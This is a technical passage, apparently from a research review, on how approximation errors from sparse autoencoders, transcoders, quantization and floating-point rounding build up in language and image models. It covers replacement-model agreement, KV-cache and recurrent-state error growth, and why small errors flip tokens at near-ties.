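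The negative sign may not hold for other models either. In Delisle and Tan's test, described earlier, a single SAE in the middle of Gemma-2-9B added 0.08 nats. Seven such SAEs would add 0.56 nats if the damage added up, but the smallest increase that Poduval and colleagues measured for ordinary SAEs in that model was nearly three times as large. This comparison is rough, because the two studies used different SAEs and texts, and an SAE at layer 2 may do more damage than one in the middle. Still, it suggests that the joint damage in Gemma could exceed the sum.

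### Replacing every MLP

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all 17 MLPs in an 18-layer research model (the first layer has no MLP) with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features. They left the attention layers in place, running normally on the altered residual stream, and checked how often the replacement model's most probable next token matched the original model's.

The two models agreed on 50% of the test prompts, which were short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text. The researchers kept only passages where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. One passage ends with "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled".

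Leaving out the confident predictions makes the test harder, because errors are least likely to overturn those. Keeping only correct predictions guarantees the original model a score of 100%, and the replacement model agrees with it exactly when it also gets the right answer. Even another model of equal quality would score below 100%, since it would make its mistakes in different places. The 50% figure is therefore a poor estimate of agreement on ordinary text, and it probably exaggerates how much predictive skill the replacement model has lost.

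The comparison between surrogates is more informative, because all of them ran on the same prompts. Agreement rose with the number of features, and cross-layer transcoders did better than ordinary ones with the same total number of features. A likely reason is that a cross-layer feature can contribute directly to many later layers, so information passes through fewer approximations before reaching the output. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" through ordinary transcoders, they found a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1, where the input has little or no accumulated error.

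Both kinds of transcoder also outperformed a simpler surrogate made of the model's own neurons, with all weak activations set to zero. However, this surrogate had no trained linear correction, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons without one do worse than transcoders on Gemma 3 4B too.

### Error terms that restore an exact match

A model that disagrees with the original on half of such prompts is a weak basis for explaining how the original works. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local replacement model" for each prompt they study. According to Barez and colleagues, this model keeps the original's attention patterns and normalization values for the prompt fixed and adds a correction at each layer.

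The correction is the difference between the original MLP's output and the surrogate's reconstruction of it, as measured on that prompt:

ε_ℓ = y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ

At the first replaced layer, adding the correction ε to the surrogate's output gives exactly the original output. The next layer therefore receives the same input as in the original model, and its own correction makes its output exact too. The same argument applies at every layer up to the logits, so no error propagates.

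Error terms would make the match exact with any surrogate, however bad. If a transcoder produced only zeros, its error term would be the MLP's entire output. Shi and colleagues note that the error terms contain whatever the transcoders fail to explain. The error terms are also specific to a single prompt, so changing one word generally makes them wrong.

A better measure is how much of the computation avoids the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph of how the features in the local replacement model influence one another, with the error terms as extra nodes. Their replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes only through features, with stronger paths counting for more. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary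 transcoders. Even with the cross-layer transcoder, then, 39% of the influence passed through at least one error term. These scores come from example graphs for this one prompt, although Shi and colleagues quote them as general results for the two methods.

Error terms can make up a far larger share of the nodes on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues tested a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

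Removing the error terms shows how much a model depends on them. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on circuits built from SAE features. Deleting the error terms of residual-stream SAEs severely disrupted the model, while deleting those of SAEs on attention and MLP outputs did less harm. This is unsurprising because a residual-stream SAE has far more to reconstruct.

A high replacement score doesn't guarantee a good replacement model either. Shabalin and Piotrowski's corrected neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders, but in graphs with 10 to 100 active features per token, neurons got lower replacement scores than one public family of transcoders and did at least as well as another.

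### How the surrogates respond to a disturbance

The local replacement model matches the original only as long as nothing changes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore disturbed the residual stream at one token in both models and followed the effects through the later layers, keeping attention patterns fixed. At each layer, they subtracted each model's undisturbed activations from its disturbed ones and compared the two differences.

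An error from one surrogate disturbs the inputs to later layers. If surrogates respond to disturbances differently from the original MLPs, errors will grow or shrink differently in the replacement model than in the original, even if every surrogate is accurate on clean inputs.

One layer after the disturbance, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The normalized squared error was about 0.4. If this error is relative to the squared length of the original model's change, it equals

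1 + r² − 2rc

where c is the cosine similarity and r is the length of the replacement model's change divided by that of the original's. With c = 0.8 and r = 1, the result is 0.4. The two reported averages are therefore consistent with changes of the right length that point in a somewhat wrong direction.

The discrepancies compounded after more layers. The direction gradually got worse, and the length became very inaccurate. A wrong length can greatly increase the error. Under the formula, a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the correct length gives an error of 0.8, but if the replacement model's change is also three times the correct length, the error is 6.4.

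Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalization values cause the wrong lengths. Normalization usually offsets any lengthening of the residual stream, but the local replacement model still divides by the stored value, so the lengthening is not offset. If this is right, the full replacement model may avoid much of the problem, because its normalization runs as usual.

Larger cross-layer transcoders matched the original model's next token more often on undisturbed text, but their responses to disturbances were slightly less accurate in direction and clearly less accurate in length. Ordinary transcoders were about as accurate as cross-layer ones in direction. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but in the largest set it then grew slightly faster.

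In other experiments in the same study, changing a feature usually had the effect that the graph predicted, but the researchers designed those experiments to limit the build-up of errors. Across 20 prompts, for example, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. The researchers calculated the altered MLP outputs once, held them fixed over three layers, and used the original model after that. They also considered recalculating the features layer by layer, but warn that this often leads to cascading errors.

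### Why another study found 98.7% agreement

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report much closer matches in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of language models that store facts about a user and look them up later. They replaced every MLP in four Qwen-3 models with public transcoders and compared each replacement model's top token with the original's on 150 prompts. For the smallest model, the top tokens matched on 98.7% of prompts.

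| Model | Same top token | Prompts with a different top token | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 98.7% | 2 of 150 | 0.0004 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 97.3% | 4 of 150 | 0.0026 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 97.3% | 4 of 150 | 0.0015 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 98.7% | 2 of 150 | 0.0012 |

Mao and colleagues used very different prompts from Ameisen and colleagues. Each prompt followed one of three templates and ended partway through a structured answer. They compared the models only on the next token. In one template, the model had to decide what to do with a stored fact, and the only valid answers were ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. In another, the answer already began with the word "User", so the next token was usually a verb.

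Such prompts can make the top prediction hard to change. If the original model gives "NONE" a probability of 0.95 and "UPDATE" 0.05, the surrogates have to shift 0.45 from "NONE" to "UPDATE" before the top token changes. In the textbook example, where "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33, a shift of 0.055 is enough.

The mix of easy and hard positions can therefore greatly change a score. For example, a replacement model might agree with the original 98% of the time when the original is at least 80% confident, and 50% of the time otherwise. It would score 98% on a test of only confident predictions and 50% on a test that excluded them, as Ameisen and colleagues' test did. On a text where 60% of the predictions were confident, it would score 79%.

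Prompts may not be the whole explanation. A KL divergence of 0.0004 nats is very low for a model with 28 replaced MLPs, given that a single SAE typically adds around 0.1 nats of loss on ordinary text. The 0.6B and 14B models also scored slightly higher than the other two, even though their transcoders were sparser and so should have been less accurate. Both results would make sense if the test included the prompt-specific error terms that Mao and colleagues add when they trace circuits, but it is unclear from their description whether it did.

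Whether the test included error terms matters for one of their conclusions. They found features in the 0.6B model that affected its decisions about stored facts, but no comparable features for extracting facts or answering from them. They cite the 98.7% agreement as evidence that poor transcoders can't explain the absence. If the test included error terms, the agreement would be high even if the transcoders were poor, and the argument would fail. Even without error terms, a match at one position in a rigid template is weak evidence that the transcoders capture everything the model does there.

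### An image model

Errors can also accumulate in image generators, because they too feed their output back in. FLUX.1[schnell] turns random noise into a picture in four denoising steps, running the same network on the result of the previous step each time. It works on a latent, a long list of numbers that it converts into an image at the end. Errors can change these numbers by any amount, whereas a language model has to pick one token from its vocabulary.

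Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, replaced all 32 MLPs in the model's first 16 blocks with transcoders. Each of these blocks has one MLP for the image and another for the text prompt. The transcoders stayed in place for all four steps, with no error terms, and the remaining blocks were unmodified.

Over 512 prompts, the replacement model's final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.784 with the original model's. For two latents of equal length, the difference between them is then about 66% as long as either one. The pictures were still recognizably the same. In the examples that Mazur and colleagues show, the replacement model kept the overall composition, the placement and rough outlines of objects, and the style. It mostly changed textures, small objects and sharp edges.

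Composition may have survived because it depends heavily on the text prompt, and the transcoders for the text MLPs were very accurate. Their squared error was at most about 1% of the variance in the MLP's output, compared with 4% to 30% for the image MLPs. The prompt also influences the picture mostly in the early steps. When Mazur and colleagues suppressed the text features for "cat" during the first two steps, the cat disappeared from 72% of the pictures, but suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it.

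Mazur and colleagues also measured how much an error grows across steps. They added error terms so that only tiny rounding differences remained, then used the resulting model for one of the four steps. Using it at the last step left the final latent almost identical to the original, with a mean squared difference of 0.00008. Using it at the first step gave a difference of 0.025, about 300 times as large. They attribute the larger difference to the later steps, which ran on the original model and could still amplify the rounding differences.

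## Errors carried in memory while the text stays the same

A replacement model can carry an error from one token to the next through its KV cache, even when it produces the same text as the original model.

Replacing the MLP in layer k with a surrogate makes the keys and values stored above layer k slightly wrong, while those in layers 1 to k stay exact. A later token that attends to the wrong entries retrieves slightly wrong information. This changes the token's residual stream, and therefore the keys and values that later tokens read from it.

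When the text is fixed, stored errors can only move to higher layers. A wrong entry in layer 15 can change what a later token stores in layer 16 and above, but not in layer 15 or below. In a 30-layer model with a surrogate in layer 10, an error can therefore pass through attention at most 20 times, however long the text is.

Stored errors are hard to observe separately because the surrogate also makes a new error at each token. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests a way to separate the two. It tested whether a model can detect tampering with its activations. The researchers added a vector to layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model while it processed a fixed message and reply, then removed the vector and asked the model about it. The model could detect the vector even though only the cached keys and values could still hold a trace of it.

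### Why attention damps most stored errors

Attention returns a weighted average of stored values. If position i has weight a_i and its value contains an error δ_i, the average changes by

Σ a_i δ_i

The weights sum to one, so this change can't be longer than the longest single error. It is usually much shorter if the errors are unrelated. For example, the equally weighted average of 100 unrelated errors of length 1 has a length of about 0.1, but if all 100 point the same way, the average has length 1.

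Most positions also receive very little attention. *Mix-Quant* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that in a context of 128,000 tokens, the 4,096 most heavily weighted tokens, about 3% of the context, received 95.8% of the attention on average. An error at any of the other tokens hardly affects the next prediction, but it may matter later if a later token attends to that position.

Errors in keys are more dangerous than errors in values because they change the attention weights. Suppose two positions have scores of 5 and 4, which softmax turns into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first key is 20% too long, its score rises to 6 and the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) mathematically separates the effect of altered values from the effect of altered weights. Averaging the altered values can't enlarge a disturbance beyond what the layer's fixed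 matrices allow, so any amplification that depends on the text comes from the change in attention weights.

*Knowledge Packs* (2026) tried to steer a model by editing its cached keys and values, but settled on editing only the values because editing the keys cut coherence to 27%. These edits were large and deliberate, and keys may have been more fragile because they also encode each token's position.

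Errors can build up faster than damping shrinks them, even in an ordinary transformer. *KVarN* (Muller, Bich et al., 2026) ran Qwen3-4B over fixed text and rounded the cache after each block of tokens, so later blocks used the rounded entries. The error in the attention outputs grew as the context got longer. Correcting the largest 5% of errors reduced the KL divergence more than correcting the other 95%, although the other 95% contained more squared error in total. The largest errors in keys were mostly errors in the vectors' length, as in the example above.

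### Memory that the model keeps rewriting

Some recent models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent layers. In Qwen3.8-27B, 48 of the 64 layers are recurrent. A recurrent layer keeps a matrix of fixed size, called its state, instead of a growing cache, and updates it at every token. Each update shrinks the old state slightly, looks up the value the state returns for the new token's key, and adjusts the state to bring that value closer to the new token's value.

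*Low-Bit GDN Recurrent-State Quantization* (2026) explains that a KV cache only gains new entries, whereas a recurrent state is an input to its own next update. An error in the recurrent state can therefore pass through the same layer thousands of times.

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQuant*, write the error in the state after token t as

E_t = A_t E_(t−1) + ε_t

Here A_t combines the shrinking and the correction, and ε_t is the new error from rounding the state for storage. Under mild conditions, A_t never increases the norm of an old error if the exact and rounded versions receive the same inputs.

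Errors can still build up. If each update keeps 99% of the old error and adds a new one of length 1 in the same direction, the total approaches 100, or 10,000 if each update keeps 99.99%. If the new errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the total in the 99% case levels off at about 7.

Yao and colleagues tested this with forced decoding over about 64,000 tokens, comparing the loss of Qwen3.8-27B with a rounded state to its loss with a 32-bit state. When they stored every number in the state with 6 bits, the excess loss grew by an average of 0.058 nats per 1,000 tokens. It averaged 3.87 nats over roughly the last 7,000 tokens, so the typical probability of the correct token had fallen to about 2% of its value with the 32-bit state. Both versions received the same text, so different tokens can't explain this growth.

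The paper's own scheme, STEPQuant, uses only slightly more memory, but it gives more bits to the parts of the state where errors last longest and rounds more finely in the rows that most affect the output. At a nominal 6 bits, the excess loss grew by 0.00018 nats per 1,000 tokens and averaged 0.0085 nats at the end.

The growth rate also depends on the text and the model. With uniform 6-bit storage, Qwen's excess loss on four shorter texts grew from 0.10 to 2.10 nats over 6,144 tokens, much faster than the long-run average. In Kimi-Linear, another model with recurrent layers, it grew only from 0.02 to 0.14 nats.

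The effect of a single rounding error fades. Yao and colleagues injected one error and measured its effect on the recurrent layer's output. Between 129 and 1,024 tokens later, the effect averaged 4.2% of its initial size in Qwen and 0.8% in Kimi-Linear. They measured this under STEPQuant, not uniform 6-bit storage, but the fading is compatible with the growth in error under uniform storage, because every token there adds a new error before the old ones have gone. Heads with longer memory generally accumulated more error. Across Qwen's 2,304 recurrent heads, the rank correlation between memory span and accumulated error was 0.80.

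Kozyrev and Maiboroda (2026), in *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization*, found that errors did not build up in the same Qwen model. They rounded the weights and activations that produce each update, but not the stored state. In the five layers they tested, the state's relative error was 13.0% after 256 tokens and 12.3% after 32,768. The rounding added 0.081 nats of loss in the first half of a 32,000-token window and 0.011 in the second half. Their company publishes the compressed model and so benefits from a good result, but the flat error is consistent with the fading that Yao and colleagues observed.

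The difference probably arises because rounding the stored state disturbs all of it at every token, including parts that the model rarely overwrites, while an error in an update mostly affects the part that the model is writing to. Later tokens with similar keys will correct that part.

Recurrent memory isn't always more vulnerable to errors than a KV cache. When Kozyrev and Maiboroda rounded the KV cache of the model's 16 ordinary attention layers to 8 bits, the harm was small but grew at later positions in the text.

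### Errors made while reading and while writing

Lu and colleagues tested whether the timing of errors matters. They rounded a model's weights and activations to 4 bits only while it read the prompt, only while it wrote the answer, or throughout. When they rounded only during reading, the model wrote at full precision but used a cache that contained errors. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks covering long documents, tool use, long-term memory and conversations.

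| Model | No rounding | Reading only | Writing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.42 | 38.32 | 36.74 | 33.59 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 63.81 | 60.18 | 59.85 | 53.34 |

Qwen lost 2.1 points from rounding during reading and 3.7 from rounding during writing. Gemma's losses were almost equal, at 3.6 and 4.0 points. Rounding during writing gave the better score in three of the ten comparisons. But rounding during reading did less damage on average, even though it probably affected far more tokens, since prompts in this kind of work can be tens of times longer than the answers.

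Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to changed tokens, because an error during writing can alter the next token and everything after it, while the prompt stays fixed during reading. This explanation is incomplete, since errors stored during reading can also change the first token of the answer or any later one. Rounding during writing also adds a fresh error to every prediction, whereas reading errors reach the predictions only through the cache.

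Rounding in both phases lowered Gemma's score by 10.5 points, more than the 7.6 points from adding the drops for each phase alone. Qwen's result is less certain because Lu and colleagues give its tool-use score with rounding in both phases as 30.70 in this comparison but 38.77 in another. With the higher score, the joint drop would be slightly less than the sum of the separate drops.

Forced decoding can remove the effect of changed tokens. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) describes a two-pass version in which the original model writes a reference text and the compressed model then follows it token by token, using its own rounded cache. Results under forced decoding can differ greatly from those in free-running generation. In *WitCert* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B with a compressed cache had the same top token as the original at 93.8% of steps under forced decoding, but in free-running generation it wrote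 a different token at the first step.

### A disturbance that stays hidden

Jaca and colleagues tracked a disturbance until the text changed. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they added a tiny random vector to the prompt's embeddings, which represent its tokens before layer 1. They then generated text greedily from the original and disturbed prompts and compared the last-layer activations at each token.

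In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began with identical text. While the text matched, the difference between their activations stayed small and sometimes shrank. It jumped after the runs picked different tokens.

Jaca and colleagues interpret this as a sign of chaos, but their growth exponent was negative during the hidden phase, so the disturbance was not growing exponentially before the token changed. The two runs separated rapidly once they were processing different text. A shrinking disturbance can still change which token the model chooses, because a trace of it may remain in the cache when two tokens are almost equally likely.

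They also tested whether attention carries the disturbance by letting each token attend only to the most recent w tokens, counting itself. With w = 1, nothing could pass between tokens and the runs never diverged. With slightly larger windows, they diverged almost immediately. With intermediate windows, they never diverged, because identical new tokens filled the window and pushed the disturbed prompt out. With large windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs diverged later.

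In the middle case, the disturbance can persist after the prompt leaves the window because tokens can still pass it on, but it has to move up a layer each time. This model has 28 layers, so with a window of 50 tokens the last trace must be gone after 28 × 49, or 1,372, identical tokens. With full attention there is no such limit.

### What carries over to interpretable surrogates

The results from STEPQuant, Mix-Quant and KVarN come from quantization, while Jaca and colleagues used an artificial disturbance. Errors from transcoders and SAEs pass through the same cache, but their sizes and growth rates may be very different.

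A surrogate adds a new error at every token, whereas Jaca and colleagues disturbed only the prompt. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) draws a similar distinction between two ways of controlling a model. A single edit to the cache influences all later tokens, while the effects of adding a vector at every step can compound across layers and tokens. A surrogate is closer to the second, so its effect need not fade while the text stays the same.

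A surrogate, however, doesn't round the model's memory. In a model with recurrent layers, it would alter the inputs to each update, much like the rounding that Kozyrev and Maiboroda tested. The growth of 0.058 nats per 1,000 tokens is therefore a poor guide to how a transcoder's errors would grow. Mix-Quant is also a closer match to a surrogate than cache rounding is, because its errors arise in the layers' computations.

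Averaging over tokens may protect a model less against surrogate errors than against rounding errors. If a transcoder has no feature for French text, its output may lack the same direction at every token of a French passage, and averaging over those tokens won't restore it. A linear map can predict much of an SAE's error, which also suggests that these errors have a repeated structure.

*Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a large public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, provides some direct evidence by reporting how much loss the SAEs add at each position in a text. The measurements were noisy, but showed signs of slightly lower added loss at the first few tokens. Stored errors might contribute to that pattern, but activations are also often harder to reconstruct later in a text, which might contribute too.

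*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports evidence that GPT-2 small is especially sensitive to errors at the first token. In many layers, that token's activation is more than ten times as long as those of other tokens, and attention heads attend to it when they have little to retrieve. SAEs reconstructed the activation very accurately relative to its length, but replacing it with the reconstruction damaged the model's predictions more than replacing the activations of other tokens. The researchers suspect that the large values at the first token matter mainly for predictions at other positions.

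## How a small error produces the first different token

A surrogate can introduce errors for many tokens before one changes which token the model picks. The size of error needed to change the token depends on whether the model decodes greedily or samples.

### The gap between the top two tokens

Greedy decoding has an exact condition. Let a be the original model's most probable token and b the runner-up, with logits z(a) and z(b). The error changes these logits by δ(a) and δ(b). The replacement model ranks b above a when

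δ(b) − δ(a) > z(a) − z(b)

The right side is the gap between the top two logits, and the left side is how far the error shifts the difference between them. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, prove that for a whole vocabulary, the choice changes if and only if the inequality holds with some token in b's place. Exact ties are a special case, which the software settles by a fixed rule such as taking the token with the lower number.

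In the textbook example, "all" leads "the" by 0.29. An error that lowers "all" by 0.1 and raises "the" by 0.1 narrows the gap to 0.09, and the model still writes "all". If both changes are 0.15, it writes "the".

Most gaps are much wider than 0.29. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured them at 2.6 million positions in text from three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*). The median gap was between 4 and 19 nats, and even a gap of 4 makes the top token 55 times as probable as the runner-up. But a small error can change the text where the top two tokens are nearly tied. About 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1 nats, and about one in 10,000 had a gap below 0.001.

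The share of gaps between the top two tokens that fall below a given small size is roughly proportional to that size. Making an error ten times smaller therefore prevents about nine tenths of the changes, but any remaining error can still change some tokens. In one of Cooper and colleagues' tests, the largest remaining difference between three types of GPU began as a discrepancy of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the first layer's attention. It changed one token out of 381,426. At that position, the top two tokens were exactly tied on one GPU and 0.0000038 nats apart on the others.

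The size of the error does little to predict where two texts will diverge. Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 100 maths problems in two number formats. The texts diverged on 59 problems. At the tokens they examined, the two runs' last-layer activations differed slightly less on these problems than on the other 41 (1.02 against 1.14), but the average gap was much smaller (0.04 nats against 5.7). The gaps differ partly because they examined the first group at the token where the texts diverged.

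The repair experiment is better evidence. Recalculating the logits at higher precision only when the gap was below 0.001, which happened at roughly 1% of steps, raised the share of identical texts from 41% to 63%.

When a small error reverses a near-tie, the new token is usually the runner-up. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared runs of five models, changing only the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. In four of the models, the new token ranked in the top two in 94% to 99% of cases and in the top three in every case. The fifth was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length. About 10% of its new tokens ranked below 50th, which a near-tie between two leading tokens can't explain.

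### What choosing a token discards

Suppose the original model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and the replacement gives it 0.40. If "all" is still the most probable token in both, both models receive the same embedding as their next input. The difference in probability doesn't affect the text, and any remaining error is in the cache.

Chu and colleagues measured that remainder for rounding errors. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the cached keys and values stayed at a roughly constant distance from those of a reference run until the two texts diverged, when the distance jumped about 40-fold. In another test, on four models, they corrected the token and its cache entry only at the positions where the token would have changed. An average of one to two corrections per text kept every text identical to the reference, even though all the other entries still had small errors.

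Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a loop that never chooses a token. It averages the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the average back into the model:

F(x) = Σ p_i(x) e_i

Here x is the current input vector, p_i(x) is the probability the model gives token i, and e_i is that token's embedding. If the probability of "all" falls from 0.44 to 0.40, the next input changes too. No step in the loop removes small differences, so they can grow.

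Jones tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic, depending on the temperature and on a steering vector added inside the network. In a chaotic loop, nearly identical states move apart exponentially. In one set of chaotic loops, the median growth rate was 0.30 per step, which multiplies a difference by about 1.35 per step. At that rate, a relative difference of 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a rounding error in 64-bit arithmetic, reaches 1% after about 107 steps.

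Jones then ran 384 loops of the smallest model twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the hardware grouped them into batches. The text changed in 173 of the 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of the 192 periodic ones. When the grouping stayed the same, the two runs were bit-for-bit identical.

As the temperature approaches zero, the average approaches the embedding of the most probable token, and the loop becomes greedy decoding except near ties. A greedy version of this loop has finitely many possible inputs, so it must eventually repeat itself.

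The loop also differs from ordinary generation in that the model receives only a fixed prompt and the latest averaged vector, with no growing text. Jones also tested a procedure with a growing text, in which Qwen2.5-7B feeds back averages while it reasons and then writes an answer. Changing the batch size from 16 to 8 changed 21% of the answers to 256 maths problems. When the same procedure fed back only the most probable token, 17.6% of answers changed, which is too close to 21% to tell the two apart. With ordinary greedy reasoning, 2.3% of answers changed, but the model also solved 89% of the problems, compared with 30% at most for the averaging procedure. So choosing tokens removes small differences, but near-ties may still change many answers when a model does poorly on a task.

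### Sampling from slightly different distributions

With greedy decoding, an error doesn't change the chosen token if the most probable token stays the same. With sampling, any change in the probabilities changes how often the model draws some token. Whether two models draw the same token also depends on how their random draws are linked.

In the earlier example, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are 0.8 and 0.2 in the original model and 0.6 and 0.4 in the replacement model. The models can both draw "yes" together at most 60% of the time, because the replacement model draws it only 60% of the time. They can both draw "no" together at most 20% of the time, because the original model draws it only 20% of the time. The models therefore agree at most 80% of the time, however their draws are linked. This limit is 1 minus the total variation distance of 0.2.

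*Accelerated Diffusion Models via Speculative Sampling* sets out the general rule and a procedure that reaches the limit. The 2025 paper describes a method that engineers use to speed up generation, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them. Here the replacement model can play the part of the small one:

1. The replacement model draws a token.
2. The original model accepts it with probability P/Q, or always if P is larger than Q, where P and Q are the probabilities that the original and replacement models give to that token.
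3. If the original model rejects the token, it draws another from those that the replacement model makes too rare, in proportion to the shortfall.

In the example, the original model accepts every "yes" draw and half of the "no" draws, and replaces the other half with "yes". It therefore outputs "yes" 60% + 20% = 80% of the time, as it should, and the two models agree 80% of the time.

If the total variation distance is d at every token, the share of texts still identical after n tokens is

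(1 − d)ⁿ

At a distance of 0.01, half of the texts have diverged after 69 tokens. About 37% are still identical after 100 tokens, and about one in 23,000 is after 1,000. The distance would have to be about 0.0007 for half of them to stay identical for 1,000 tokens.

Real distances vary from token to token. In *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved that the expected number of rejections in a text is the sum of the expected distances at each position, averaged over texts that the large model would write. This result allows for varying distances and doesn't assume that successive tokens are independent. The chance of at least one rejection can't exceed the expected number of rejections. So if the expected distance is 0.01 at every position, at most 20% of texts can diverge within 20 tokens, however the errors cluster. Over 100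 tokens, the bound reaches 100% and gives no information. Yin and colleagues also proved that no other accept-or-reject scheme can have fewer rejections on average without distorting the large model's distribution.

The same logit error can change token probabilities by very different amounts. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) explains that softmax amplifies logit differences when probabilities are in the middle of their range and suppresses them near 0 and 1. If two tokens have equal probabilities, a shift of 0.04 in their logit gap changes each probability by 0.01. If one of them has a probability of 0.99, the same shift changes it by only 0.0004.

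The accept-or-reject procedure needs both models' probabilities for each draw. Two models that run separately can share a list of random numbers instead. In Gumbel sampling, the program adds a random number to each token's log probability and picks the token with the highest total. If both models use the same random numbers, they pick different tokens only when their probabilities differ enough to change which total is highest. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* shows that with this method the models pick the same token at least as often as with an older method that also needs no communication. In the "yes" or "no" example, they agree 80% of the time, which is the limit, but with a larger vocabulary they can agree less often than the limit allows.

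If the models draw independently, even two copies of the same model soon write different texts. Both pick the same token with probability Σ P(i)². After "So long and thanks for", this is

0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08² = 0.33

The copies therefore disagree on the first token two thirds of the time. After ten tokens as uncertain as this one, only about one pair of texts in 60,000 would still match. *Trees from Marginals* (2026) notes the same problem in speculative decoding, where comparing independent draws leads to rejections even if the same model drafts and checks the tokens. So when texts are sampled independently, differences between them are not evidence that a surrogate has changed anything.

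### Rounding as the smallest possible swap

The mildest replacement changes only how the computer rounds its results. Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores 7 binary digits of a number's fractional part. FP16 stores 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23.

Because the computer rounds after each addition, the order of a sum can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Software uses the order that runs fastest, which depends on the type of GPU and the batch size. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why a public chatbot can give different answers to the same question at temperature zero. Repeating a calculation with the same batch gives identical results, but the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server.

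In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with greedy decoding on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, using 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The output text differed between runs for over 90% of the problems in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32. A problem counted as different if any of the 12 runs differed from the others, so the share for a single pair of runs would be lower.

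Across the 12 combinations, accuracy on MATH500 had a standard deviation of 1.04 percentage points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. The length of the answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of 2,774 tokens in BF16 and 139 in FP32. The paper's better-known figures, about 9 percentage points and 9,000 tokens, come from AIME'24, a competition test with only 30 problems, where a single changed answer moves the accuracy by 3.3 points.

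One of their examples is a near-tie. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a gap of 0.125 nats. In another run the two were practically equal at about 46.65%, and the model wrote "have". Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step accounts for the whole change. Cooper and colleagues also found a median gap of 0.125 nats at the first different token when they compared GPUs in BF16. In Du and colleagues' experiment, 30 of the 59 texts diverged at an exact tie.

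Du and colleagues used a single type of GPU and changed only the number format, comparing BF16 with FP16. With up to 256 tokens per answer, TinyLlama wrote identical texts for 41% of the prompts in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and for 36% and 30% in two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. Several controls help to identify the cause:

- Each format reproduced its own texts every time, and the software's strictest settings for repeatable results left the 41% unchanged. Random variation between runs therefore can't explain the differences.
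- Running the same BF16 weights with BF16 and then FP32 arithmetic gave 42% identical texts. Du and colleagues take this as evidence against the choice of GPU routine as the cause. But the routines differed in this comparison too, so it mainly shows that the texts can part even when the stored weights are the same.
- When both runs used FP32 throughout, all texts were identical.
- When both runs used FP32 arithmetic but started from weights stored in BF16 and FP16, 88% were identical. Low-precision arithmetic therefore causes most of the divergence, and the slightly different stored weights cause the rest.

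The table compares the results of the three studies. The last column uses FP32 arithmetic, in some cases with weights stored in 16 bits.

| Study | What changed between runs | Model and test | Texts that differed in 16-bit arithmetic | Texts that differed in FP32 arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | GPU type, number of GPUs, batch size | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | over 90% | 2.2% |
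| Cooper and colleagues | GPU type | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH500 | 93% | 0.4% |
| Cooper and colleagues | GPU type | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 80% | 0% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Make-up of the batch | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH500 | 25% | 0% |
| Du and colleagues | BF16 or FP16 | TinyLlama, GSM8K | 59% | 12% |

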